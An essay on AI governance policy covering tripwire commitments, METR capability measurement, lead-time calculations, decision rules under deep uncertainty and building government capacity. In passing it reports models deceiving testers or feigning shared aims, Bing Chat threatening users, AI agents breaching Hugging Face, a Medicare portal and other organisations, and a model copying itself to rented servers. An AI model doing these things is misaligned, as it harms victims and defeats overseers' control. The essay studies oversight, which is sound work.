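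The *trigger* is the test result at which the commitment takes effect. It indicates that a model may be near a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. His example is the ability to give an attacker a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Because tests are only approximate, he recommends a "buffer" that makes the safeguards compulsory when a model seems close to the tripwire. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

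Someone then has to decide whether the model has reached the trigger. A company has a financial interest in concluding that it has not, so Karnofsky wants outside auditors and, eventually, regulation. Agreeing on the response in advance should make this decision faster, because people only have to argue about whether the trigger has been met.

In the weapons example, the *response* requires the developer to deploy the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

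People who expect dangerous AI soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can both accept such a commitment, because the doubters expect to pay for little more than testing. It also gives a company's security staff a goal to work toward. Some of that work would help against dangers nobody has foreseen, since securing a model's weights makes them harder to steal whatever the model can do.

But Karnofsky thinks testers will probably never fully rule out a tripwire capability in a model. Some companies now apply safeguards when their tests cannot rule out such a capability. He also suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Without the clause, careful companies might lose the race, but in a close race every company could find a reason to use it.

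People may also rewrite the triggers as models approach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a 2020 commitment to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have now done these things, or nearly done them, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should pause now, as they would have promised in 2020. An advocate of monitoring could answer that the imagined trigger was a poor one, because a model can deceive a tester in an experiment without being able to cause serious harm. That answer is reasonable, but people could say the same kind of thing about any trigger after a model has crossed it, so a binding commitment would need a rule about who may change the trigger and when.

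Karnofsky imagined that governments might be able to turn tested commitments into regulation around late 2026, about two years after he wrote. The main step so far in the United States is weaker. The five-step roadmap reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a framework for the government to test advanced models, but participation is voluntary.

### Who is watching

METR publishes the best-known trend, but it cannot evaluate every model. Each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and the version last updated in May 2026 had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

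The research institute Epoch AI also publishes the figures in *METR Time Horizons*, but it takes them directly from METR, so the matching trends on the two sites are not independent evidence.

Governments also run their own tests. The United Kingdom founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and 11 jurisdictions have such bodies, according to the five-step roadmap. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The British institute also wrote Inspect, the open-source testing software that METR adopted in January. When METR ran five models on both Inspect and its old software, two of them scored significantly higher on the old software. Shared tools make results from different testers easier to compare, but switching tools can change scores in a way that looks like a change in capability.

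All these testers have difficulty seeing what happens inside companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that developers first use their most capable models internally, without external oversight, to build new models and automate safety checks. An outside tester who waits for a public release therefore starts late. The document calls for secure systems for notifying authorities of internal uses above a regulatory threshold. It also lists shared incident reporting as a priority, and such reports matter most for abilities that nobody thought to test.

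### Evidence-based policy and its critics

In July 2025 the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 19 others argued in the journal *Science* that policy can help produce evidence, so governments should not simply wait for it. They proposed encouraging developers to test models before release and to work with trusted outsiders, and requiring major companies to disclose more about their safety practices to governments and the public.

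The group also wanted governments to monitor harm after release. It found no precise standards for who must report an AI incident, what counts as one, or whom to inform, and suggested learning from an American law on reporting cyberattacks. It wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, since companies' terms of service often forbid the methods they need. A researcher testing for misuse, for instance, may have to bypass a model's safeguards, and could lose access for doing so.

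In an earlier article, published online in 2024, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell responded in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the available evidence gives a biased picture of the dangers. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and a good safety record can mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the tenth ended in disaster.

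A demand for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic, as it was for the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The *Science* article acknowledges that the tobacco industry used inconclusive studies this way. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, a critic of climate action in 1990 and members of Congress opposing California's AI bill in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance does not show that the politicians were wrong about AI, since people with no interest in delay can also find the evidence weak. Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 2024 article's authors had industry ties it did not disclose. The *Science* version lists such ties.

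Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two types of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, for example by forbidding a certain use. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report an incident. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because these rules produce the missing knowledge.

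They propose 15 such rules. Developers would have to register advanced models, report on internal and independent risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down, and monitor its effects after release. Other rules would protect whistleblowers and require prompt reports of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States each fully met only one of the 15 goals, having a government institute for AI.

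Much of the plan depends on written records. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because opponents can use the documents in court. A legal duty to document risks would remove that option. Courts could also compare a company's records with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason not to fall behind.

Critics might call the rules burdensome, or fear that the information will lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list, and that if disclosures persuade lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy has worked as intended. These are good replies, but a harder problem is that process rules do not themselves stop anything. A government that learned of a dangerous capability from a mandatory report would still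 have to decide on a substantive response and carry it out in time.

### Waiting for demonstrated harm

Some people want stronger evidence than any capability test could supply. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to California's bill, saying there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues also quote Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at Stanford, who dismissed action on AI discrimination because he saw no "massive evidence" that the problem existed. The investor Martin Casado would keep existing regulation until people understand the *marginal* risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other computer systems.

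When lawmakers respond to harm that has already occurred, they can see who was hurt and how, so they don't have to guess as much about what a rule should target. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them against. Anyone who accepts that argument has good reason to distrust rules based on such estimates.

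The approach works well when harms are small, frequent and reversible. Karnofsky similarly thinks that noticing and reacting may be the best way for governments to handle risks that build up over many incidents. The approach works badly for a rare catastrophe, because the first accepted evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Casado's condition is less strict, since researchers can study marginal risk before anyone is hurt, for example by comparing novices who use a model with novices who use a search engine. But if nobody can measure what the model adds, his condition also keeps existing rules in place indefinitely.

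### The lead-time condition

The main objection to monitoring is that it may be too slow even when everyone accepts the evidence. Detecting a capability, deciding what to do and putting safeguards in place must together take less time than the capability takes to become dangerous.

If the capability grows at a steady rate, a short calculation shows how early the response has to start. Let *D* be the level at which the capability becomes dangerous, *d* the time it takes to double, and *R* the time for the whole response. While the response is under way, the capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *R*/*d*. The safeguards will be ready in time only if the trigger *T* satisfies

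$$T \le \frac{D}{2^{R/d}}$$

Suppose safeguards take 12 months to prepare and the capability doubles every 4 months. The capability will double three times before the safeguards are ready, reaching 8 times its starting level. The trigger therefore has to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level.

Measurement error lowers it further. If a model's true ability could be *m* times the measured value, the trigger has to be *m* times lower:

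$$T \le \frac{D}{m \times 2^{R/d}}$$

METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026 was about 2.3 times its estimate. Using that ratio as the margin lowers the trigger from one eighth of the dangerous level to about one eighteenth. The table shows the result for several doubling times that METR or press reports have given for the 50% time horizon, again assuming a 12-month response.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Trigger as a share of the dangerous level | Trigger with a 2.3-fold margin for error |
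|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 17-fold | 1/17 | 1/39 |
| 3.6 months (Faisal, November 2026) | 10-fold | 1/10 | 1/23 |
| 4 months (Newsroom America, METR's original chart) | 8-fold | 1/8 | 1/18 |
| 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | 7-fold | 1/7 | 1/16 |
| 196 days (METR, models since 2019) | 3.6-fold | 1/3.6 | 1/8 |

The doubling times are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of between 5-fold and 11-fold a year.

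If a model became dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about one working month, the trigger would be 20 hours at a doubling time of 4 months. The 160-hour threshold is illustrative, and nobody has shown that a model would become dangerous there. METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable until it introduced its new suite in November 2026, so for most of that year a regulator could not have told whether a model had reached the trigger. With the 2.3-fold margin, the trigger would be about 9 hours. METR's instrument covered that range, but Claude Opus 4.6, at an estimated 12 hours, would already have crossed the trigger in February.

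A trigger this low risks false alarms, especially if Naam is right that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far less ability on real work than METR's chart suggests. How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Tighter security for a model's weights is useful even if the model proves harmless, while a long halt in development may waste a great deal.

Revising a test can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR revised its task suite in January. A rule with a three-hour trigger would have applied to GPT-5 only under the new suite. The direction of the error also depends on the success rate the rule uses. According to METR, correcting for noise in its estimates of task length would lower the leading models' 50% horizons, but might raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Regulators would need to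 specify both the success rate and the version of the test, and decide what happens when the testers improve it.

Governments and companies can change nearly every term in the formula. When METR's revised suite narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the required margin fell from 4.4 to 2.3, which gives almost four more months to respond if the doubling time is 4 months. Shortening the response helps even more. If officials have agreed on the safeguards and developers have built them in advance, so that the response takes 3 months, the trigger can be set at about 60% of the dangerous level, before allowing any margin for error. This is the best argument for if-then commitments, though they achieve little without such preparation. A commitment to pause would also give more time to respond, because the developer's own model would stop improving, but its competitors might continue.

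Two assumptions in the formula favour monitoring. The first is that capabilities grow smoothly, which may not hold for a particular ability even when the overall trend is steady. The Singapore Consensus reports that new AI cyber capabilities abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The second is that safeguards at the leading companies are enough. The Singapore Consensus also estimates that models whose weights anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best models. Nobody can recall these models once they are public, and users can remove their safeguards relatively easily. Even a regulator who detected a capability on the day it appeared in a leading model would have at most about a year to prepare for its spread.

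### How long detection took in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long detection can take. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on July 20, nine days after it began. AI agents gained access to a Medicare portal on June 18, and the government learned of it 12 weeks later, on September 10. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations, at least three months after the first incident in April.

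OpenAI's delay is the time it took to identify the source of an attack, while the other two include any time between discovery and disclosure. Time before disclosure matters just as much to a regulator, which cannot respond to something it has not heard about. A capability that doubles every 4 months grows by about 5% in nine days and by about 60% in 12 weeks. If a 12-month response began after a 12-week delay, the trigger would have to fall from one eighth of the dangerous level to about one thirteenth.

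Reporting deadlines could shorten such delays, but even a promptly reported incident means that a model can already do some harm, whereas a test can have a trigger far below the dangerous level. Society still has time to respond if the first incidents are much less serious than the worst ones the capability could cause.

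## The case for policies that hold up across many futures

Monitoring works best if clear signs appear before AI becomes dangerous. If there is little warning, precaution works better. A government that cannot tell which of these futures it faces can look for a policy that does tolerably well in both. The field of decision making under deep uncertainty studies how to find such policies. Its practitioners have worked mainly on water supply, flood defence and military planning, and writers on AI governance have begun to borrow their methods.

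The field draws partly on a 1982 argument at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND had put much effort into computer simulations of combat when Argentina landed forces on the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. While the fleet was still at sea, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics questioned what use that insight was. RAND researchers later answered that a model that cannot predict a war can still show which plans would fail, and under what assumptions.

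### Testing the policy instead of the forecast

In a conventional analysis, experts agree on how likely each future is and then rank the options by expected value. If they cannot agree on the probabilities, they never rank the options. Opponents of a policy can also attack the forecast behind it without discussing the policy's merits.

Analysts of deep uncertainty start with a proposed policy, work out how it would fare in many different futures, and look for the ones in which it fails. They ask how likely those futures are only after identifying them. People who disagree about the odds may find that most of their disagreement doesn't matter, because the policy works in all but a few futures.

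Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. Good forecasts are still useful, and analysts can test a policy against several rival sets of probabilities. The field's handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), covers five approaches. Two of them, robust decision making and adaptive pathways, have influenced work on AI.

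### Robust decision making

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes robust decision making as a cycle of four steps.

1. *Framing.* The people involved in the decision list the actions they could take, the uncertainties outside their control, their measures of success, and how all these are connected. For AI, the uncertainties might include how fast a capability grows and whether tests can detect it.
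2. *Running the cases.* Analysts use a computer model to work out how each policy performs in a very large number of futures. They don't treat any future as the expected one.
3. *Finding the failures.* They search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure. A monitoring policy might turn out to fail mainly when a capability doubles in under four months and the government needs over a year to respond.
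4. *Weighing trade-offs.* The participants decide whether a change that fixes a weakness is worth its cost. They then revise the policy and run the cycle again, until they settle on one that performs well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures.

The method draws on an older RAND technique, assumption-based planning, which helped the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners look for "load-bearing" assumptions, those whose failure would make the whole plan fail. They can then try to make an assumption less likely to fail, prepare for its failure, or watch for signs of it. An obvious load-bearing assumption in the case for monitoring is that lead time will be longer than the response takes. Reporting deadlines make that assumption more likely to hold, and building safeguards in advance prepares for its failure.

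Nobody has a validated model of how AI policy affects the chance of a catastrophe. Analysts who test policies against many simulated futures reply that their models only need to trace what follows from different assumptions. That is a fair reply for uncertainties somebody can name, such as the speed of progress, but analysts can't directly model an ability nobody has thought of. They can only model its possible effects, for example by simulating a future in which some unspecified AI ability disables a power grid.

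### Adaptive pathways and signposts

Robust decision making often produces a plan that changes over time, and the adaptive pathways method is a way to design one. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described it in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using water management in the Rhine Delta as their example. When Dutch scientists published new climate scenarios in 2006, officials had to update every plan that relied on the old ones. The government wanted plans that depended less on any particular set of scenarios, and the method grew out of that need.

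Planners first ask what conditions would make a policy fail, then when those conditions might arrive. Suppose a dike protects a city until the sea has risen by one metre. That rise is the dike's "tipping point" in every climate scenario, and the scenarios differ only in when it is reached. Planners then find the tipping points of other measures, such as a higher dike that would work up to two metres. They draw the possible sequences of measures on a map that looks like a metro plan, where each line is a measure and each interchange is a chance to switch. They use the map to choose what to do now and which later options to keep open.

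The plan also needs signposts, which are developments to watch, and trigger values, at which officials start the next measure. A trigger has to come well before the tipping point. If the higher dike takes 15 years to build and the sea rises by one centimetre a year, work must begin once the sea has risen by 85 centimetres, 15 centimetres short of the tipping point. The same reasoning put the trigger for an AI capability far below the dangerous level, although the AI capability doubles while the sea in this example rises steadily.

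Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, some of whom were involved in the work, describe the British and Dutch programmes as two of the world's largest real applications of the method in flood risk management. Someone also has to monitor the signposts, and Hermans and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, study who should monitor what, when and for whom in the Dutch programme.

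Dutch researchers judge a signpost by whether it is measurable, timely, reliable, convincing to decision-makers, and connected to an institution that can act. METR's time horizon did badly on most of these criteria for much of 2026. METR could not measure it reliably above 16 hours, critics disputed its meaning, and no law attached a consequence to it. A tide gauge has none of these problems, so the success of adaptive planning for floods is only limited evidence that it would work for AI. Planners could choose signposts that are easier to observe, such as incidents or the share of AI research that AI does, but some of these would appear late.

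### How much the decision rule decides

A policy that performs well across many futures may still do badly in some of them, so a government has to decide how to weigh good results against bad ones. An invented example shows how much this decision matters. The government can restrict AI development now, only monitor it, or build response capacity with limits that take effect if stated conditions are met. AI may prove harmless, dangerous with warning, or dangerous without warning. Higher scores are better.

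| Option | Harmless | Dangerous with warning | Dangerous without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Monitor only | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Build capacity with conditional limits | 90 | 80 | 30 |

A government that follows maximin restricts now, because the worst score under restriction is 50, against 30 for building capacity and 0 for monitoring.

Under minimax regret, the government asks how far each option could fall short of what would have been best. The regret of option *a* in world *s* is

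$$R(a,s) = \max_{b}\,u(b,s) - u(a,s)$$

where *u* is the score and *b* ranges over all the options. The government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best available scores in the three worlds are 100, 80 and 50, which gives these regrets:

| Option | Harmless | Dangerous with warning | Dangerous without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
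| Monitor only | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Build capacity with conditional limits | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Building capacity now ranks first. If the government instead trusts a forecast that gives the three worlds probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, it should choose monitoring, which has an expected value of 87.5, compared with 84.5 for capacity and 59.5 for restriction. Each rule leads to a different choice from the same facts.

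The forecast doesn't have to change much to alter the last result. At 60%, 30% and 10%, monitoring and capacity tie at 81. In general, capacity has a higher expected value than monitoring when

$$p_{\text{warning}} + 3\,p_{\text{no warning}} > p_{\text{harmless}}$$

Under these scores, restricting AI can have the highest expected value only if danger without warning is more likely than not. Someone who favors restriction therefore needs either a very pessimistic forecast or a reason to give the worst case extra weight.

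A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option the government would never choose can change its decision. Suppose officials add a total halt to AI development, which scores 20, 20 and 75. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody would choose it under this rule. But it raises the best available score in the world without warning from 50 to 75. The largest regret of building capacity becomes 45, while that of restriction stays at 40, so the government should now restrict. An official can therefore influence the outcome by deciding which options to list.

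Analysts of deep uncertainty often use a simpler test, counting the futures in which a policy meets a minimum standard. The choice of standard then matters just as much. If the standard is 50, only restriction meets it in all three worlds. If it is 80, capacity meets it in two worlds, monitoring in one and restriction in none.

The scores in the example are made up, so they aren't evidence for any of the options. But the example shows that two officials can agree on every fact about AI and still want different policies. Calling a policy "robust" doesn't settle their disagreement until they agree on a rule for choosing between policies. Their decision then depends heavily on that rule, where it would otherwise depend on a forecast.

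### The value of keeping a choice open

In the table, the decision is final, but a government that waits may learn which world it is in. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open when better information may arrive before the decision. If waiting would bring useful information, an irreversible step needs a stronger case than its expected value alone would suggest. Three economists showed this in 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in work on preserving natural areas and Claude Henry in work on investment.

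In another invented example, a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model, which nobody could recall afterwards. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe and publishing it is worth 10, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and publishing it is worth −30. Publishing now has an expected value of 2, so it seems worthwhile. But if a year of study would show whether the model is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9, the company could wait and publish only a safe model. Waiting would then be worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2.

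If the company learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth only 1.2, because it then faces the same gamble with a smaller prize. The option value, which comes entirely from learning, is 7.2 minus 1.2, or 6.

Option value therefore favours restraint when a step is hard to undo and people will get the information without taking it. It can also favour going ahead if people can only learn by using the technology and can stop when something goes wrong. Suppose the company would learn nothing from studying the model, but could run it on its own servers for a year, see what users do with it, and withdraw it with a loss of 2 if it proves dangerous. This trial is worth 0.8 × 9 minus 0.2 × 2, or 6.8, which is better than publishing now or waiting. The calculation depends on the harm during the trial staying small, which it may not if the capability could cause a catastrophe on first use.

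Restrictions can also be hard to undo. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect, and that changing course can be difficult and costly. It makes the same argument against a 2025 proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a broad ban on state rules would probably have lasted without Congress putting anything in their place. Advocates of precaution and of monitoring can both appeal to option value, but they disagree about whether a premature restriction or a premature release would be harder to reverse. A restriction with an expiry date preserves more option value than a permanent one, but published model weights cannot be made to expire.

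### What governments could build now

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, apply this thinking to AI policy. They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently later. They start by assuming that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight will take years to build.

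Winter and Bullock propose that governments require AI companies to publish some safety information and report more sensitive information confidentially, with independent audits added later. Governments would also protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken, fund public and independent testing bodies, set security standards for model weights, and recruit technical staff before they need them. An agency would define which models count as the most advanced, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. As evidence that reporting need not be a heavy burden, Winter and Bullock cite an abandoned American rule that would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months.

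The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money on such measures. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost many times over. Similar reasoning about small chances of huge losses makes strict precaution hard to limit. They would answer that a ban might sacrifice benefits as large as the danger, while a wasted testing programme loses only public money. That is a real difference, but a government with a finite budget can't use it to decide which measures to fund first.

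Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer a method for choosing policies. By "capability" they mean something a government can do, such as contain a deployed model, not an ability of the AI. They argue that governments prepare badly when they rank risks by likelihood. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

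The method has three steps. Researchers first build a library of crisis scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This should keep the library from filling up with the kinds of scenarios that worry people most. Of the 15 scenarios that American planners once used to derive a national list of capabilities, 12 involved terrorism. For each scenario, raters then judge whether each government capability would apply, whether officials could deploy it without special preparation, whether any substitute exists, how well it would work and what side effects it would have. Finally, a government picks a rule, such as "helps in many scenarios without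 backfiring", and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

The team has rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and says its rankings are tentative. In the pilot, officials could typically have improvised only one of the 13 in time. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the ranking rules. When the team counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model rose to 32%, the highest share. The team advises starting with coordination, by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking now whether working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators would function during a crisis.

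Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules give similar rankings, a government could act before settling its attitude to risk. This seems to conflict with the invented example above, where every rule gave a different answer. The difference probably comes from what each comparison includes. Every scenario in the pilot's library is a crisis, so applying the rules never involves weighing a capability's usefulness against its cost in a world where AI proves harmless. The agreement among rules may help a government decide what to prepare first, but it is little help in deciding whether to restrict AI.

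This approach suits unmeasured capabilities because a government can plan its response to one without knowing whether any current model has it. For example, it can ask who would detect a model that had copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power that agency would use. Some of the answers would be equally useful if an unforeseen ability caused a crisis instead.

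Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a much more sceptical view of AI. They argue that policy should aim mainly for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments would support incident reporting, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, and would help defenders, such as the people who secure software, to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, since these fail as soon as somebody else obtains it. Resilience doesn't depend on measuring a model. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI carried it out.

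Much of this list would also suit Winter and Bullock, which supports the claim that some policies make sense across very different beliefs. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and openly available models, and they accept that such policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A policy that promotes resilience in a world of ordinary AI may therefore increase the danger in a world with superintelligent AI. It is also hard to see how a society could recover from an event that killed most people.

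### When to use the capacity

A government with the staff, information and legal powers to respond still has to decide when to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), sorts policies by how much they depend on when AI reaches roughly human ability across most economically valuable work. Technical expertise in government, good testing and international forums are worthwhile whether that happens in 2030 or in 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if it happens soon, and waiting to help displaced workers makes sense only if it takes longer.

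The RAND team would base different policies on different evidence. Security measures would be set before a model's release, based on what it can demonstrably do. Support for research would continue regardless of forecasts. Help for workers would depend on changes in jobs and wages, although governments would have to set up the programmes beforehand. The team also wants clear triggers for reassessing plans that assume slow progress, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. At the growth rate Faisal cites, AI would be able to complete two-week tasks by about March 2027.

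Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They note that AI systems have already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable, and that policy did not change much in response to any one of them. They conclude that people can't specify thresholds well in advance and that the right response depends on context. Somebody who favours if-then commitments could draw the opposite lesson, that governments may have done little because nobody had committed them to do anything. In the RAND approach, crossing a trigger starts a discussion, which is more flexible than an automatic response but easier to prolong.

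Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that governments should act on much less evidence. They study AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small failure can spread. In such systems, they argue, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the costs of acting early often just add up. Suppose the damage from a spreading failure starts at 1 and doubles every week, and extra safeguards cost 10 a week. After four weeks, the safeguards have cost 40 and the damage without them would be only 16, so they look wasteful. After eight weeks, they have cost 80, but the damage without them would be 256.

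Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators might have to change safety standards in response to interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm, without waiting for the final results. They would reserve this for risks that could spread quickly, and they stress how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, such as power or water networks.

The argument is persuasive for temporary safeguards on a system that controls infrastructure. It is weaker for a general halt, because the losses from a halt may multiply too. Sarma and colleagues point out that investments in research compound over time, and Winter and Bullock think a richer society may be better at preventing catastrophes. Interim results also produce more false alarms than final ones, so the case for acting on them is strongest when the action does little harm and officials can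 reverse it if the final results are reassuring.

### Does building capacity avoid the hard choice?

Critics can object that even a well-informed, well-staffed government stops nothing until it uses its powers. None of these proposals specifies an AI capability at which a government must halt a project. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should invest in capabilities that only some futures would require. Winter and Bullock accept that if serious dangers are appearing, preparation will not be enough and substantive regulation could be necessary. Companies continue to develop AI while governments prepare, so building capacity first also leaves the burden of proof with the regulator.

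One reply is that every other policy needs the same capacity. A treaty limiting computing power would require inspectors, secure ways to share information and people who understand AI chips, and a ban that officials could not enforce would stop very little. Winter and Bullock add that an international ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one can support capacity-building in the meantime without giving up their aim.

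The capacity to respond faster also lets a government wait for better evidence before it acts, so it is less likely to act on a false alarm.

These replies show that capacity is worth having, but they don't help if the danger comes without warning. In the invented example, building capacity scored 30 in that world because it included conditional limits. If those limits were missing or never took effect, its score would fall towards 0, the same as monitoring's. If it fell below 10, restriction's largest regret would be smaller than that of building capacity. The case for building capacity therefore depends heavily on conditional limits, its least popular component.

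The proposals also conflict over that component. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. But in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the lack of any one could make the response fail. A government that followed Winter and Bullock might learn about a dangerous model in time but have no legal way to shut it down. Lawmakers could reduce both risks with a narrow power that applies only after a stated finding, expires quickly and is subject to court review. They would still have to specify the finding, which for an unmeasured capability cannot be a test result that confirms the danger.

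## Safeguards triggered when a capability cannot be ruled out

The companies that build the most advanced AI models test each new model for dangerous capabilities. If they cannot show that the model lacks a capability, they apply the safeguards they would use if the model had it. This practice combines the testing used in monitoring with a precautionary response to unclear results.

### How the burden of proof moves

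A company could instead wait for a positive finding before it strengthened its safeguards. The two rules compare as follows:

| Test result | Wait for a positive finding | Act unless the capability is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability clearly absent | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |
| Inconclusive | Ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| Capability clearly present | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

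Requiring stronger safeguards when a capability cannot be ruled out, rather than only when it has been demonstrated, changes who has the burden of proof. People who want to release the model with ordinary safeguards must prove that this is safe, instead of people worried about the model having to prove that it is dangerous. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the test result is inconclusive, which is always the case for an unmeasured capability.

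Anthropic adopted the second rule in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which might miss emerging risks, and began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. It also dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer between its tests and the threshold. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) had found that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. The change therefore moved the burden of proof to the developer, but it also replaced a numerical margin with a judgement about how far below the threshold is enough.

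The rule makes sense when safeguards do little harm compared with the harm they could prevent. Suppose a company rules out a capability only if its probability is below 5%. By the formula for comparing false alarms with missed dangers, safeguards are worth applying at 5% if the loss they cause when unnecessary is less than one nineteenth of the loss they prevent when the capability is present. A filter that blocks a few kinds of question could easily meet that condition, but a long halt in development might not. This helps explain why companies usually respond to an inconclusive test by adding safeguards and then releasing the model.

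### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 adds protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, but expected that a model in the near future might. It then released its next major model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3, but had ruled out a need for ASL-4.

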